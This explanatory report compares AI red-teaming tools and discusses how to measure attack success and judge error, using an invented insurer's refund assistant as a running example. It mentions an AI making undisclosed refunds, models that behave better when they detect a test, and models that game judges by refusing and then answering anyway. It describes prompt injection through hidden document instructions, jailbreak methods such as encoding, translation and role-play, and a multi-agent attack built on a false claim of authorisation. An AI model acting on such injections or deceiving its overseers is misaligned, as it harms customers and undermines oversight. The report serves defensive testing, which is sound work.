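PyRIT used to require some knowledge of Python, but testers now have two easier ways to use it. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* describes a command that runs a ready-made "scenario", a package of attacks, datasets and scorers for a subject such as scams or data leaks. The other is CoPyRIT, a browser interface for testing a system by hand. These options make PyRIT more accessible to the lawyers, clinicians and linguists whom CSET worried about, although someone with technical skills must still connect it to the system.

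### PyRIT in practice

Lopez Munoz and colleagues first demonstrated PyRIT on Gandalf, a game from the security firm Lakera in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. The game has ten levels, with stronger defences at each. PyRIT used GPT-4o to write the messages and succeeded on levels 1 to 4. In one published conversation, the scorer judging the attempt returned "true" even though the chatbot had misspelled the password.

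Microsoft's work on its Phi-3 models is a more realistic example. The red team spent six weeks preparing hundreds of prompts and testing candidate models in 15 categories of harm. For the text models, the team imagined a low-skilled attacker who would ask for harmful content in plain English, and an intermediate one who would use encodings, less common languages and published jailbreaks.

PyRIT sent prompts in bulk and ran the low-skilled attacker's longer conversations. Testers tried the more sophisticated conversations by hand. After several rounds of testing and retraining, the models produced much less harmful content in every category. No comparison team worked without PyRIT, so it's hard to say how much of this improvement depended on the tool. But converting, sending and scoring over a thousand prompts by hand for each new candidate model would clearly have taken far longer.

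### garak

garak works more like a conventional vulnerability scanner. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, compare it to Nmap, a program that finds the computers and services on a network by sending packets and analysing the responses. garak does the same with prompts and replies.

Its names for the parts of the loop take some getting used to:

- A **generator** is the connection to the system under test, which generates the replies. The system can be anything that holds a dialogue, even if it contains no language model.
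- A **probe** is a packaged test that sends one kind of adversarial input.
- A **detector** is a judge that looks for one kind of failure in the replies.
- A **buff** alters the prompts, much like a converter in PyRIT.

A program called the harness selects the probes, runs them and passes the replies to suitable detectors. A probe designed to get a model to repeat abuse needs a different detector from one designed to get it to recommend software that doesn't exist. garak records each attempt and reports how often the system passed for each combination of probe and detector. A pass means only that the detector didn't find the failure it checks for.

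Derczynski and colleagues designed garak both for penetration testers who want to explore a system and for security teams who want to check new models automatically. They note that many of these teams have little experience building AI. Aracan (2026) imagines such a team in *Red team your AI model with garak*, a tutorial from the software company Red Hat. The team has just launched an internal chatbot on an open-weight model, and somebody asks whether anyone has tested it for jailbreaks. garak suits this team because they can run its existing probes on the model without designing their own attacks.

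Stock probes can give the insurer the baseline that Givre recommends, but they don't cover its own policies or refund rules. The insurer could write extra probes, since garak is extensible, but it would need a Python programmer.

Lopez Munoz and colleagues wrote in 2024 that PyRIT differed from garak by supporting longer conversations and media other than text. The two tools now have more in common. PyRIT's scanner includes a group of encoding tests named after garak. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* reports that PyRIT 1.0.0, released in July 2026, added other techniques from garak.

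### Promptfoo

In Promptfoo, the tester writes a configuration file in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. According to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), a paper that presents a competing tool, the file defines the test cases and the systems to test. For red teaming, the file also describes the application's purpose and lists the plugins and strategies to use.

A plugin generates inputs that test for one kind of failure, such as revealing another customer's data. It can use the description of the application, so the insurer's tests would be about policies and claims. A strategy changes how those inputs reach the target, perhaps by encoding them or spreading the request over a conversation. A grader, often a language model with written criteria, then marks each reply as pass or fail.

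The number of tests grows quickly. If the insurer chose four plugins with ten inputs each, it would have 40 basic tests. Two strategies that each altered every input once would add 80, for a total of 120. Running each test five times would bring the total to 600.

Colleagues can also read Promptfoo's configuration file to see which risks it covers, and compare it with last month's version. The file is close to a written threat model and has the same weakness, because Promptfoo can generate tests only for the risks that somebody thought to include. For example, if the description doesn't mention that the assistant can issue refunds, the plugins may produce few tests about refunds.

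*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* also argues that evaluation suites measure a system but don't support all of a red team's work. It proposes using an AI agent from the company Dreadnode instead. The tester describes an objective in ordinary language, and the agent assembles the attack, runs it and writes the report. This could save a lot of set-up time, although the claim comes from people who offer the product. A tester would still have to check which attacks the agent chose and whether they fit the threat model.

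### Inspect

Inspect can run almost any test of a model, including tests of knowledge, coding and dangerous abilities. The tester supplies a set of tasks (which would be attacks in red teaming), a procedure for the model to follow, and a scorer. This is why CSET places Inspect near the harness end of its scale.

Even its simple scorers involve choices that affect the result. One compares a number in the reply with the correct answer. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, it can ignore currency symbols and thousands separators, so "$1,200" matches "1200", but it keeps the percent sign because "60%" is ambiguous. The insurer could use this scorer to check whether the assistant quotes the correct refund, but would need a claims specialist or a more elaborate judge to decide whether an explanation of flood cover is misleading.

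### Choosing between them

The table describes what each tool is best suited to. A team with enough programming skill could extend any of them.

| Tool | What it tests | Who is likely to run it | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | Models and applications, including long conversations, images and audio | Professional red teamers; others can use the scanner or the browser interface | Actions that don't appear in the reply |
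| garak | Known weaknesses in a model or chatbot | Security staff who want a quick baseline | Failures that depend on a company's own documents, tools and rules |
| Promptfoo | One application, against a chosen list of risks | Software developers and security staff | Risks missing from the configuration file |
| Inspect | Any behaviour that testers can turn into a task and score | Researchers and evaluators who can program | Attacks that the testers don't supply |

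For the insurer, garak would be a reasonable first step, and Promptfoo would be a good way to test the finished assistant. PyRIT would be more useful for testing hidden instructions in brokers' documents, because it can handle both the storage and the assistant in a single attack. The insurer has less reason to use Inspect unless it employs people who want to build their own evaluations.

### Can PyRIT test an AI agent?

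The insurer's assistant counts as an agent because it can issue refunds. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) examines how well PyRIT handles such systems. The alliance and the OWASP AI Exchange, a project that publishes guidance on AI security, compared PyRIT with their earlier guide to testing agents. The guide covers 12 kinds of threat, including false memories, changed goals and agents that collude.

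The evaluators installed PyRIT in an isolated environment and connected it to GPT-4. They wrote scripts for situations such as an agent trying to keep administrator powers it had received temporarily. The scorers gave either a yes-or-no answer or a grade from 1 to 5. The evaluators then assessed how well PyRIT supported each stage of an exercise, from preparation to reporting.

| Level of support | What the evaluation found |
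|---|---|
| Full | Sending prompts in bulk, holding longer conversations, altering prompts, using several scorers at once, and logging and exporting results |
| Available with custom prompts and scorers | Testing whether a model accepts a more powerful role, a false memory or a new goal |
| Partial | Testing tool misuse, because PyRIT sees what the model writes but not which tools it uses; detecting gradual changes over long tasks |
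| None | Tracking an agent's internal state; testing several agents that work together |

The alliance also found that PyRIT collects plenty of data but produces few finished reports, and that beginners may struggle with its many options. An expert still has to choose the objectives, find suitable models to write and score the attacks, and investigate the results.

These findings describe PyRIT's features but provide little evidence of how many real weaknesses it would find. The alliance gives coverage percentages, such as 95% for core red teaming and 40% for checking an agent's actual behaviour, but doesn't explain how it calculated them. The refusal counts in its test plan are examples of the expected output, so they don't show how well GPT-4 resisted attacks.

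The "agents" were also simulated, as the alliance acknowledges. The prompts told GPT-4 that it had a new role or had received permission earlier, but the model had no real role to exploit and no stored memory to corrupt. Seeing whether a model refuses to change a database it can't reach is not a very demanding test.

Some of the criticisms seem out of date. The alliance says PyRIT has no official library of attack patterns and connects mainly to OpenAI, Azure and generic web services. Microsoft's documentation from May 2026, a month before the evaluation came out, already listed ready-made scenarios and connections to Anthropic, Google and applications in a browser. Version 1.0.0 followed in July.

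The limitation on tool use matters more to the insurer. In an invented example, the team repeats its test in a copy of the system with dummy payment software and changes the hidden instruction to a request for a $1 refund. The assistant announces a refund in 12 of 200 replies. The payment records show nine refunds, but only six match an announcement. The other three happened in conversations where the assistant never mentioned a refund.

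A judge that read only the replies would report 12 successes, but six of them would be refunds that never happened. It would also miss the three refunds that the assistant made without telling the customer. Those three are probably the most serious, because nobody reading the conversations would notice them.

PyRIT allows custom scorers, so the insurer could write one that checks the payment records after every attempt. The alliance describes this kind of connection as an extra step. The insurer would have to provide a programmer, a safe copy of the payment system, and help from the staff who run it, since none of these come with Microsoft's free download.

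## Do shared tools make red teaming repeatable?

Open-source tools make it easy to rerun a red-team test, but they help less with getting the same result, and so far they do little to make results from different tools consistent. If the insurer's security team saves its 40 documents and its PyRIT settings, a colleague can repeat all 200 attempts next month, which would be hard to do from one tester's notes on a conversation. But the rerun may give a different success rate. And if another team tests the same assistant with garak, it may conclude that the assistant is safe when the PyRIT test suggested otherwise.

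### What a rerun needs

To rerun a test, a colleague needs more than the name of the tool. The table lists what the insurer should record.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Tool version | A new release may change the probes or the default judge |
| Probes | The colleague needs the exact text, including translated and encoded versions |
| Attacking model, if a model writes the prompts | Another model would write different attacks |
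| Snapshot of the model under test | The developer may update a model without changing its name |
| System instructions and data | A new refund rule or policy document can change the assistant's answers |
| Sampling settings | They control how much the replies vary |
| Judge, with its instructions and pass mark | Another judge may count different replies as failures |

The main sampling setting is temperature. An LLM calculates how likely each possible next word is and then picks one. A higher temperature makes it pick unlikely words more often, while at a temperature of zero it almost always picks the most likely word.

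The insurer often has no control over the model snapshot. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) left commercial models out of its study of AI judges partly because companies update or withdraw them without notice. Once that happens, nobody can rerun the original test, however good the records are.

A record such as "judged by GPT-4" is also incomplete without the judging prompt. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) covers 37 models and five kinds of judging prompt, and treats each combination of model and prompt as a separate judge.

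Full conversations are also worth keeping, because a team that later distrusts its judge can rescore the old replies without repeating the attacks. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of multi-turn attacks, gives a good example of a log. For each turn, it includes the attacking prompt, the reply, every judge's score and reasons, and a note if the judge is the same model as the target.

Testers can also use a log to check whether the attack reached the assistant. If the insurer's document search never finds the broker's document, the assistant won't issue a refund, and the test will appear to pass. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) recommends designing test software so that an undelivered attack can't appear in the results. Otherwise, a colleague could repeat the test exactly and get the same false pass.

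### Same test, different numbers

Repeating a test exactly will usually give a slightly different result, because the model generates words partly at random. The insurer's team found 15 real successes in 200 attempts. If the true rate is 7.5% and nothing changes, anywhere from about 8 to 22 successes in the next 200 attempts would be normal. A drop to 10 after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked.

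Small improvements take many attempts to confirm. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a team needs about 3,700 prompts for each version of a system to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation, though hosted commercial models may still give different replies to identical requests. But if customers use the assistant at a higher temperature, a test at zero is less realistic and may miss failures that occur only in less likely replies.

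Adaptive attacks are harder to repeat because each message depends on the previous reply. *GreyZone* (2026) describes an attack on an application with several AI agents. The application rejected the red-teaming service's first request. The service then claimed to have authorisation, an agent accepted the claim, and the service told that agent to contact another one. A slightly different refusal at the start might have led to a different attack. Replaying the saved messages only shows whether that conversation still works, so the insurer has to rerun the whole attack several times to test the method.

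### One attempt or fifty

Two teams can also get different success rates from identical replies if one measures how often a single attempt succeeds and the other measures how often at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A 2% success rate per attempt therefore becomes about 64% over 50 attempts. The insurer should use 2% to estimate how often a single attempt will work, and 64% to estimate how likely an attacker who makes 50 attempts is to get through.

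Researchers sometimes compare a success rate based on many attempts with one based on a single attempt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a jailbreaking paper by Huang and colleagues, who reported an 89% success rate for their own method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a well-known rival. They had generated 392 replies per request with their own method and picked the most promising one, but had generated only one reply per request with the rival method. Even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

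Chouldechova and colleagues then tried harmful requests on another Llama 2 model without any jailbreak. They sampled 50 replies to each request at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests worked at least once. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks on that model, the best scored 88% and many scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone claiming that a sophisticated attack works should show that it beats sending the plain request 50 times.

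The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts don't affect one another. Neither is usually true. Suppose 100 harmful requests succeed 2% of the time on average. If each one has a 2% chance of working, about 64 will work at least once if each is tried 50 times. If two always work and the other 98 never do, the average is still 2%, but only two will work.

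Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their experiments. The average success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20% over most temperatures. But at higher temperatures, more requests had at least a small chance of working, so the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose.

Attempts can also affect one another. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts, while one whose account the company closes after ten attempts will do worse.

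A tester can account for differences between requests by estimating how widely their success rates vary. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes SABER, a method by Feng and colleagues that does this and can predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts from the results of 100. That could save the insurer a lot of money, but the prediction applies only to the kinds of attack in the sample.

### When the judge is wrong

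Suppose a judge catches 90% of successful attacks (its sensitivity) and correctly dismisses 95% of failed ones (its specificity). The insurer makes 10,000 attempts, of which 500 (5%) succeed. The judge catches 450 of those and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,500 failed attempts, adding 475 false alarms. The tool therefore reports 925 successes, a rate of 9.25%, and more than half of them are false.

The same errors can make an improvement look smaller than it is. If a repair cuts the true rate from 5% to 1%, a drop of four-fifths, the reported rate falls by little more than a third, to 5.85%. Even if the assistant never failed again, the reported rate would still be 5%.

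These error rates are realistic. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, a 2026 paper about AI agents with memory, a person checked an AI judge's verdicts on 855 replies that agents had given without using memory. The judge caught 79 of the 83 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 35 of the 772 safe ones. It would therefore put the unsafe rate at 13.3%, compared with 9.7% based on the person's labels.

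Other judges do far worse. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges on 596 replies labelled by people. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies. A team could make a system look many times safer just by choosing a different judge.

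Schwinn and colleagues found that AI judges were often only slightly better than chance at judging the output of adversarial attacks. Their more than 6,000 human labels covered only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded plain refusals, which are easy to judge and make up most of the output in many tests. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt a judge's verdict that an attack succeeded, but it doesn't show that judges get half of all replies wrong.

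Judge errors become much worse when a test counts the best of many attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply, and a judge with 95% specificity makes its mistakes independently. Over 50 attempts at the same request, there is a 92% chance that the judge will flag at least one reply as harmful (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Schwinn and colleagues found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts with small random changes to the prompt. In one of their comparisons, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after they corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several apparent successes for each request instead of stopping at the first.

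Asking several judges to vote may not help, because on some kinds of request the judges in the same study agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

The insurer can check its judge by having people read a sample of the replies. Its team has read the 18 replies that the rule flagged and found three false alarms. It should also read some of the 182 that the rule passed, since any attacks the rule missed are among them. The team can then correct the reported rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate from it and dividing the result by the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. In the example above, that gives (9.25 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), which is 5%.

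The correction works only if the judge's error rates stay the same on the new replies. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge makes more false alarms on one system and misses more failures on the other, so the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. The insurer should therefore check the judge separately on each system it wants to compare.

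*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) presents an open-source library that tests whether a judge changes its verdict when someone reformats or paraphrases a reply. In preliminary results, no combination of judge and settings was reliable on every test.

### Four scanners, four answers

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, ran four tools on the same four models: garak, PyRIT, Giskard (from the company of the same name) and Meta's CyberSecEval, which focuses on code. The table gives the success rates each tool reported for its jailbreaks.

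| Tool | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |

A buyer using garak would conclude that jailbreaks work on GPT-4o more than half the time, while one using Giskard would put the figure at 8% and rank GPT-4o as the safest of the four models. Results are somewhat more consistent on which model is weakest. Command R did worst in three of the tools, and Mistral Small did worst in PyRIT.

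The models and all the tools have changed since 2024, so the table is no guide to choosing a tool today. But the reasons for the disagreement still apply. Each tool used its own prompts and judges. Brokman and colleagues labelled over 1,000 replies by hand and found that the judges made errors in all four tools. In the worst case, garak's judges were wrong about 37% of successful attacks. Some of the judges' rules were very crude. One treated a reply as a refusal because it contained the word "unethical", although the model was offering to produce unethical content.

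*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers at Fujitsu, measured how much the judge alone can change the result. The researchers ran garak on three models, then changed the judge while keeping the attacks and replies the same. In 22 of 25 attack categories, garak's own judges and a general AI judge disagreed on more than 5% of replies. In six categories, they disagreed on more than half.

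Erez and colleagues used another AI model as a referee to find out which judge was right. Across the 22 categories, garak's judges agreed with the referee 72% of the time and the general AI judge 89%. In one category, which tests whether a model will support false claims, garak's judge agreed with the referee on only 2% of replies. A rerun with the same judge would probably repeat most of those mistakes, so a consistent result can still be wrong.

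The referee could be wrong too. It matched human labels on 93% of 200 replies, but those labels came from one person, the paper's first author. Garak's own judges were more accurate than the AI judges in four of the 22 categories, so the insurer shouldn't replace them all. Replacing only the few worst would have raised accuracy from 72% to about 82% and added 15 cents to the cost of a scan. At that price, a company has little reason to rely on the default judges without checking them.

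The prompts can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a widely cited comparison of jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which hardly anyone would call dangerous. They thought that answering only one of ten requests about politics would clearly break OpenAI's rules. A model that helps with such requests will get a bad score even though its answers are useful.

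A fairer comparison uses the same prompts, judge and number of attempts for every model. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports roughly this kind of comparison, done at Scale AI, which sells red-teaming services. The team sent 1,849 requests to six models. One open-weight model gave harmful answers to 44% of them, while the two best closed models did so for fewer than 1%. Judge error is unlikely to explain such a large difference, but it could easily change the order of the two best models.

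Oathout and colleagues also write their scoring rules before testing, because two reviewers can read the same conversation and disagree about whether it is a problem. Graders score each request before they see the reply, since a dangerous answer makes the question look more malicious. The insurer could do both with any tool.

Brokman and colleagues want regulators to set a minimum accuracy for the judges in scanning tools. If a tool's judge fell below that minimum for one type of attack, the tool would not qualify to test for that type, however many prompts it had. The proposal is sensible because buyers can easily count a tool's prompts but will rarely label 1,000 replies to check its judge.

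### What does a clean result prove?

Suppose the insurer repairs the refund tool, makes 300 independent attempts to trigger a false refund, and gets none. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately this upper limit.

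That is useful, but it doesn't show that the attack is impossible. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about a 39% chance of getting a refund.

Detecting rare failures takes far larger tests. Kaur calculates that if a model fails once in 1,000 prompts, a test of 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a popular public set) will miss the failure 59% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, or about 30,000 if the model fails once in 10,000. For help with biological weapons, where even one failure could be a catastrophe, developers need other kinds of evidence as well.

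Kaur still sees some value in benchmarks. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the true failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps distinguish between them. The mathematics is decades old, as Kaur acknowledges, and the failure rates are assumptions. But a company can easily calculate in advance what a clean result would allow it to claim, and few seem to do so.

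The 300 attempts also have to be independent. If the insurer tries 30 documents ten times each, attempts with the same document will tend to give the same result. Statisticians correct roughly for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.9%. If each document always gave the same result, the insurer would in effect have made just 30 attempts, and the limit would be almost 10%.

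Published results often omit the information readers need to make this correction. In its report on Claude 2, for example, Anthropic said that four of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. It had sampled five responses per prompt but didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, so readers can't work out how often a user would get a bad one. Kaur looked at nine public reports on leading models and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and attempts.

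If an expert tester sends 100 messages and bases each one on the last reply, Kaur counts the campaign as one trial, not 100. But one good trial can provide strong evidence. Suppose a campaign would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign does not break the model, that result is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean replies to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate was 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

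The tester has to know that the campaign would break a dangerous model. The insurer could check this by having its testers attack a copy of the assistant with the new payment check removed. If they can't get a refund from that copy either, their failure against the real assistant proves very little. This control won't help if a model recognises a test and behaves better during it.

These calculations apply only to the kinds of attack in the test. A developer could send a million English prompts and learn nothing about how the model responds in Swahili. Gaikwad (2026) makes this point in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, against claims that automated red teaming can replace people because it finds more failures in standard benchmarks. The developers chose the list of harms, and neither software nor a person who works only from that list will find harms outside it. Gaikwad found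 harms in a current open-weight model that appeared with non-English prompts but not with English benchmarks. This supports using testers from different backgrounds, as in Microsoft's alliance of university labs, even when a tool can send more prompts.

### CSET's recommendations

CSET similarly concluded after its 2024 workshop that red teaming can prove a weakness exists but can't guarantee that there are none. It would therefore treat the results as a snapshot of what can happen under particular conditions, not as an assurance of safety.

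Organisers should first say what they are measuring. If they want to know how well a model's safeguards work, they should always test a version without them for comparison. CSET also suggests counting how many characters or words testers have to change in a prompt to get past each version's safeguards. That would be easy to repeat, but it may not measure how hard an attack is. A long jailbreak copied from a website may take no effort, while a skilled tester may need a week to find the one word that works.

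CSET also recommends testing whole systems, repeating the tests regularly, and releasing a product to a small group of users first to see how they behave. It also suggests specifying the few things a model may do instead of listing everything it mustn't. This would suit the insurer's assistant, because nobody can list every bad use of a refund tool, but the insurer can say exactly when a refund is allowed and test for any other use.

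Companies should publish enough about an exercise for outsiders to judge how good it was, and a standards body such as NIST should collect the best practices. CSET accepts that companies have reasons to keep some details secret, but most of what a reader needs to interpret a result, such as the number of attempts and the accuracy of the judge, would not reveal trade secrets or help attackers.

CSET is less certain about how to get companies to do any of this. Making them liable for harm from their models might encourage better testing, but the harm from an AI's output is hard to quantify, and liability might not make companies more open about their tests.

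### Passing the published test

Anyone can download the probes in an open-source tool, including the people whose system the tool will test. They can train a model to refuse those exact prompts, add a filter that recognises them, or adjust the system instructions until the score improves. Published prompts can also accidentally end up in a model's training data.

This can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose the insurer's product team sees the 40 test documents and adds a filter for the phrases they contain. The security team reruns its test, and the number of successful attacks falls from 15 to zero. Then a colleague writes 40 new documents that give the same instruction in different words, and 14 of 200 attempts succeed. (These figures are invented.) The filter stops the test documents but hasn't made the assistant much safer.

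Kaur distinguishes between a model that refuses particular wordings and one that avoids the harm itself. Attackers have got past the first kind by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or turning it into role-play. Kaur therefore recommends that developers also report how the model performs against kinds of attack they didn't use while improving it.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* reports that adding one sentence of refusal before an otherwise unchanged harmful reply reversed between 39% and 88% of the AI judges' verdicts. A model trained to score well with such a judge may learn to refuse first and then answer the harmful question anyway.

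The obvious remedy is to keep some probes secret, and Kaur suggests that independent bodies look after them. But outsiders can't rerun a test they can't see, so secrecy removes one of the main advantages of open-source tools. A reasonable compromise is to use public probes to compare systems and find known weaknesses, and secret ones to decide whether a product is ready. The secret probes can become public once testers have replaced them.

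The insurer can do this on a small scale by withholding ten of its 40 documents from the product team. If the assistant resists the other 30 but obeys several of the withheld ones, the team has probably fixed how it handles those 30 without fixing the underlying weakness. Once the product team has seen the ten documents, the insurer can add them to its regression tests, and the security team will have to write new ones to withhold.

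## How do companies use the tools in routine security work?

Companies use the tools to look for new failures and to check that old ones haven't come back. The second practice comes from ordinary software engineering. After fixing a bug, engineers write a regression test that fails if the bug returns. They add it to the build pipeline, the automated steps that test and release software whenever it changes. The insurer can treat a red-team finding the same way.

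Microsoft has described some of its own practice, but much of the other published material is advice, often from companies that sell testing software. For example, Aracan's garak tutorial for Red Hat helps readers run a first scan on hardware they already own. It shows what Red Hat recommends, but not how Red Hat tests its own products.

### From a finding to a regression test

Suppose a weekly PyRIT scan reports that the insurer's assistant issued a refund after reading a broker's document. Someone on the security team confirms the finding by reading the saved conversation, checking the payment records and repeating the attack in ten new conversations. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) summarises a buyers' guide from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance. According to the guide, human verification of serious findings is a core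 expectation, and a promise of one-click testing is a warning sign.

The finding then needs a named owner who can change the part that failed. Here the owner is an engineer on the product team, who adds a check to the refund software and a sentence to the system prompt telling the assistant to ignore instructions in brokers' documents.

Someone could easily delete that sentence later. Braintrust, which sells software for evaluating AI products, warns that if only the red team's report explains why an instruction exists, a person editing the prompt may not realise that it is a security measure. If a colleague deleted the sentence to shorten the prompt, the payment check would still block the refund, but a regression test that recorded whether the assistant tried to issue one would reveal the change.

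Braintrust advises teams to decide which input reproduces the attack and what the application should safely do instead. The insurer's assistant should answer the customer's question without using the refund tool. If the test checked only for refunds, an assistant that refused to discuss any document from a broker would pass, so the team also needs tests with harmless documents.

Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents RAMPART, an open-source framework for writing both kinds of test. RAMPART uses PyRIT's attacks, but PyRIT mainly helps security researchers explore a finished system, while RAMPART is for engineers who are still building one. An engineer writes each test in pytest, a common testing tool for Python, and connects it to the agent through a small adapter. The test can check which tools the agent used and what they did, so it could catch refunds that the assistant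 never mentioned. When an engineer connects the assistant to a new source of documents, the same code change can include a test for hidden instructions in those documents.

Microsoft used RAMPART before releasing it, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*. CyberScoop reports that the company has used it to investigate reported flaws in its own products. Staff reproduced a flaw, looked for variants, then patched and retested them. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads the team responsible for RAMPART, said this reduced a week of manual work to hours. The only account of the time saved comes from Microsoft.

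Microsoft wants engineers to write the tests, run them, and treat failures like any other bug. This makes sense for tests that run several times a day, since the security team can't attend to each run. But an engineer who has just fixed a flaw has a reason to write a test that the fix will pass. The security team should therefore supply the attacks and approve the test. The engineer should also run the test on the version without the fix to check that it detects the flaw.

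The security team can close the finding once the test fails on the old version, passes on the new one and runs in the pipeline. OWASP's *AI security testing* also tells teams to calculate the risk that remains after a fix, which will rarely be zero for prompt injection.

### OWASP's eight phases

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, divides an exercise into eight phases, the last of which includes regression tests. The security company NeuralTrust (2026), which contributed to the manual, described the phases when the draft came out in July. The table applies them to the insurer.

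| Phase | What testers do | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Agree on goals, skills and rules of engagement | Use a copy of the payment system, never the real one |
| Reconnaissance | Learn about the system's design and defences | Try to identify the model from the way it refuses requests |
| Attack surface mapping | Find every point where someone could influence the system | List everyone who can add documents, including brokers |
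| Exploitation | Carry out the attacks | Plant hidden instructions |
| Persistence | See whether an attack outlasts one conversation or gains more powers | Check whether an instruction saved in a customer's file affects later conversations |
| Impact assessment | Measure the damage | Add up the false refunds and exposed records |
| Reporting | Score the results in a way others can reproduce, and explain them | Give the number of attempts and the judge's error rate |
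| Remediation | Turn successful attacks into regression tests and monitoring rules | Add the document to the pipeline, and alert staff to similar refunds |

The fifth phase covers attacks with delayed effects, such as an instruction that the assistant stores and follows a week later. The insurer's 200-attempt test would have missed these because each attempt started a new conversation and ended after one reply.

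The monitoring rules in the eighth phase are also useful because regression tests cover only attacks that testers have already found. An alert for unusual refunds might catch a new attack. The manual is guidance, so it doesn't show how many companies work this way. Few could go through all eight phases each time someone edits a prompt.

### What to run, and when

Siva Kumar told IT Brew that engineers can run RAMPART tests in continuous integration (that is, when code changes), before a release, and as regular regression tests. The insurer could divide its work along similar lines:

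| When | What runs | Time | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | Five regression tests, 20 attempts each | About 11 minutes | A repaired flaw that has fully returned |
| Every week, and when the model changes | All saved attacks in several versions, harmless questions, and garak's stock probes | Overnight | Smaller increases in the failure rate |
| Before a major release | People attack the assistant, with tools to repeat what they find | Days or weeks | Failures that nobody has written a test for |

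Testing speed limits how many attacks can run on every change. NelsonKumari (2026), a developer at Microsoft, built a testing framework that runs 45 attacks in just under five minutes. At that pace, repeating each attack 20 times would take about 100 minutes, and few engineers would wait that long to make a small change. The 11 minutes in the table is the time for 100 attempts at the same pace.

Twenty attempts are enough to notice when a serious flaw comes back. If the flaw works 40% of the time, at least one attempt will almost certainly succeed. But with 20 attempts per run, about one run in five would miss a flaw that works 7.5% of the time, and about four in five would miss one that works 1% of the time. The weekly tests need many more attempts to find these less reliable flaws.

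A pipeline that starts only when the insurer's engineers change something would miss an update to the hosted model, so tests also have to run on a schedule.

A release is major if it gives the assistant a new tool, a new source of documents, a new kind of user or a new model. Saved tests are least useful in these cases because the testers wrote them for a different system.

### Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent

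A company that doesn't want to assemble PyRIT's components can use Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent, which runs them automatically. The agent is part of Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. According to Microsoft, it starts with a set of prompts for each category of harm and uses PyRIT to alter them, for example by reversing the letters in a question about how to loot a bank. A specially trained model simulates the attacks, and other software evaluates the replies. The agent produces a scorecard of attack success rates.

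Microsoft recommends using the agent when choosing a model, when upgrading or fine-tuning one, and before deployment. In an example on Microsoft's community site, a developer tested one document-search application with three small models. The attack success rate was 0% with GPT-4o mini, 2% with a Llama 3.1 model and 12.5% with a Hermes 3 model. However, GPT-4o mini ran behind Microsoft's content filter, which blocked many of the attacks, while the other two ran in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The test is therefore a reasonable way to choose between complete set-ups, but it doesn't show which model is safer on its own.

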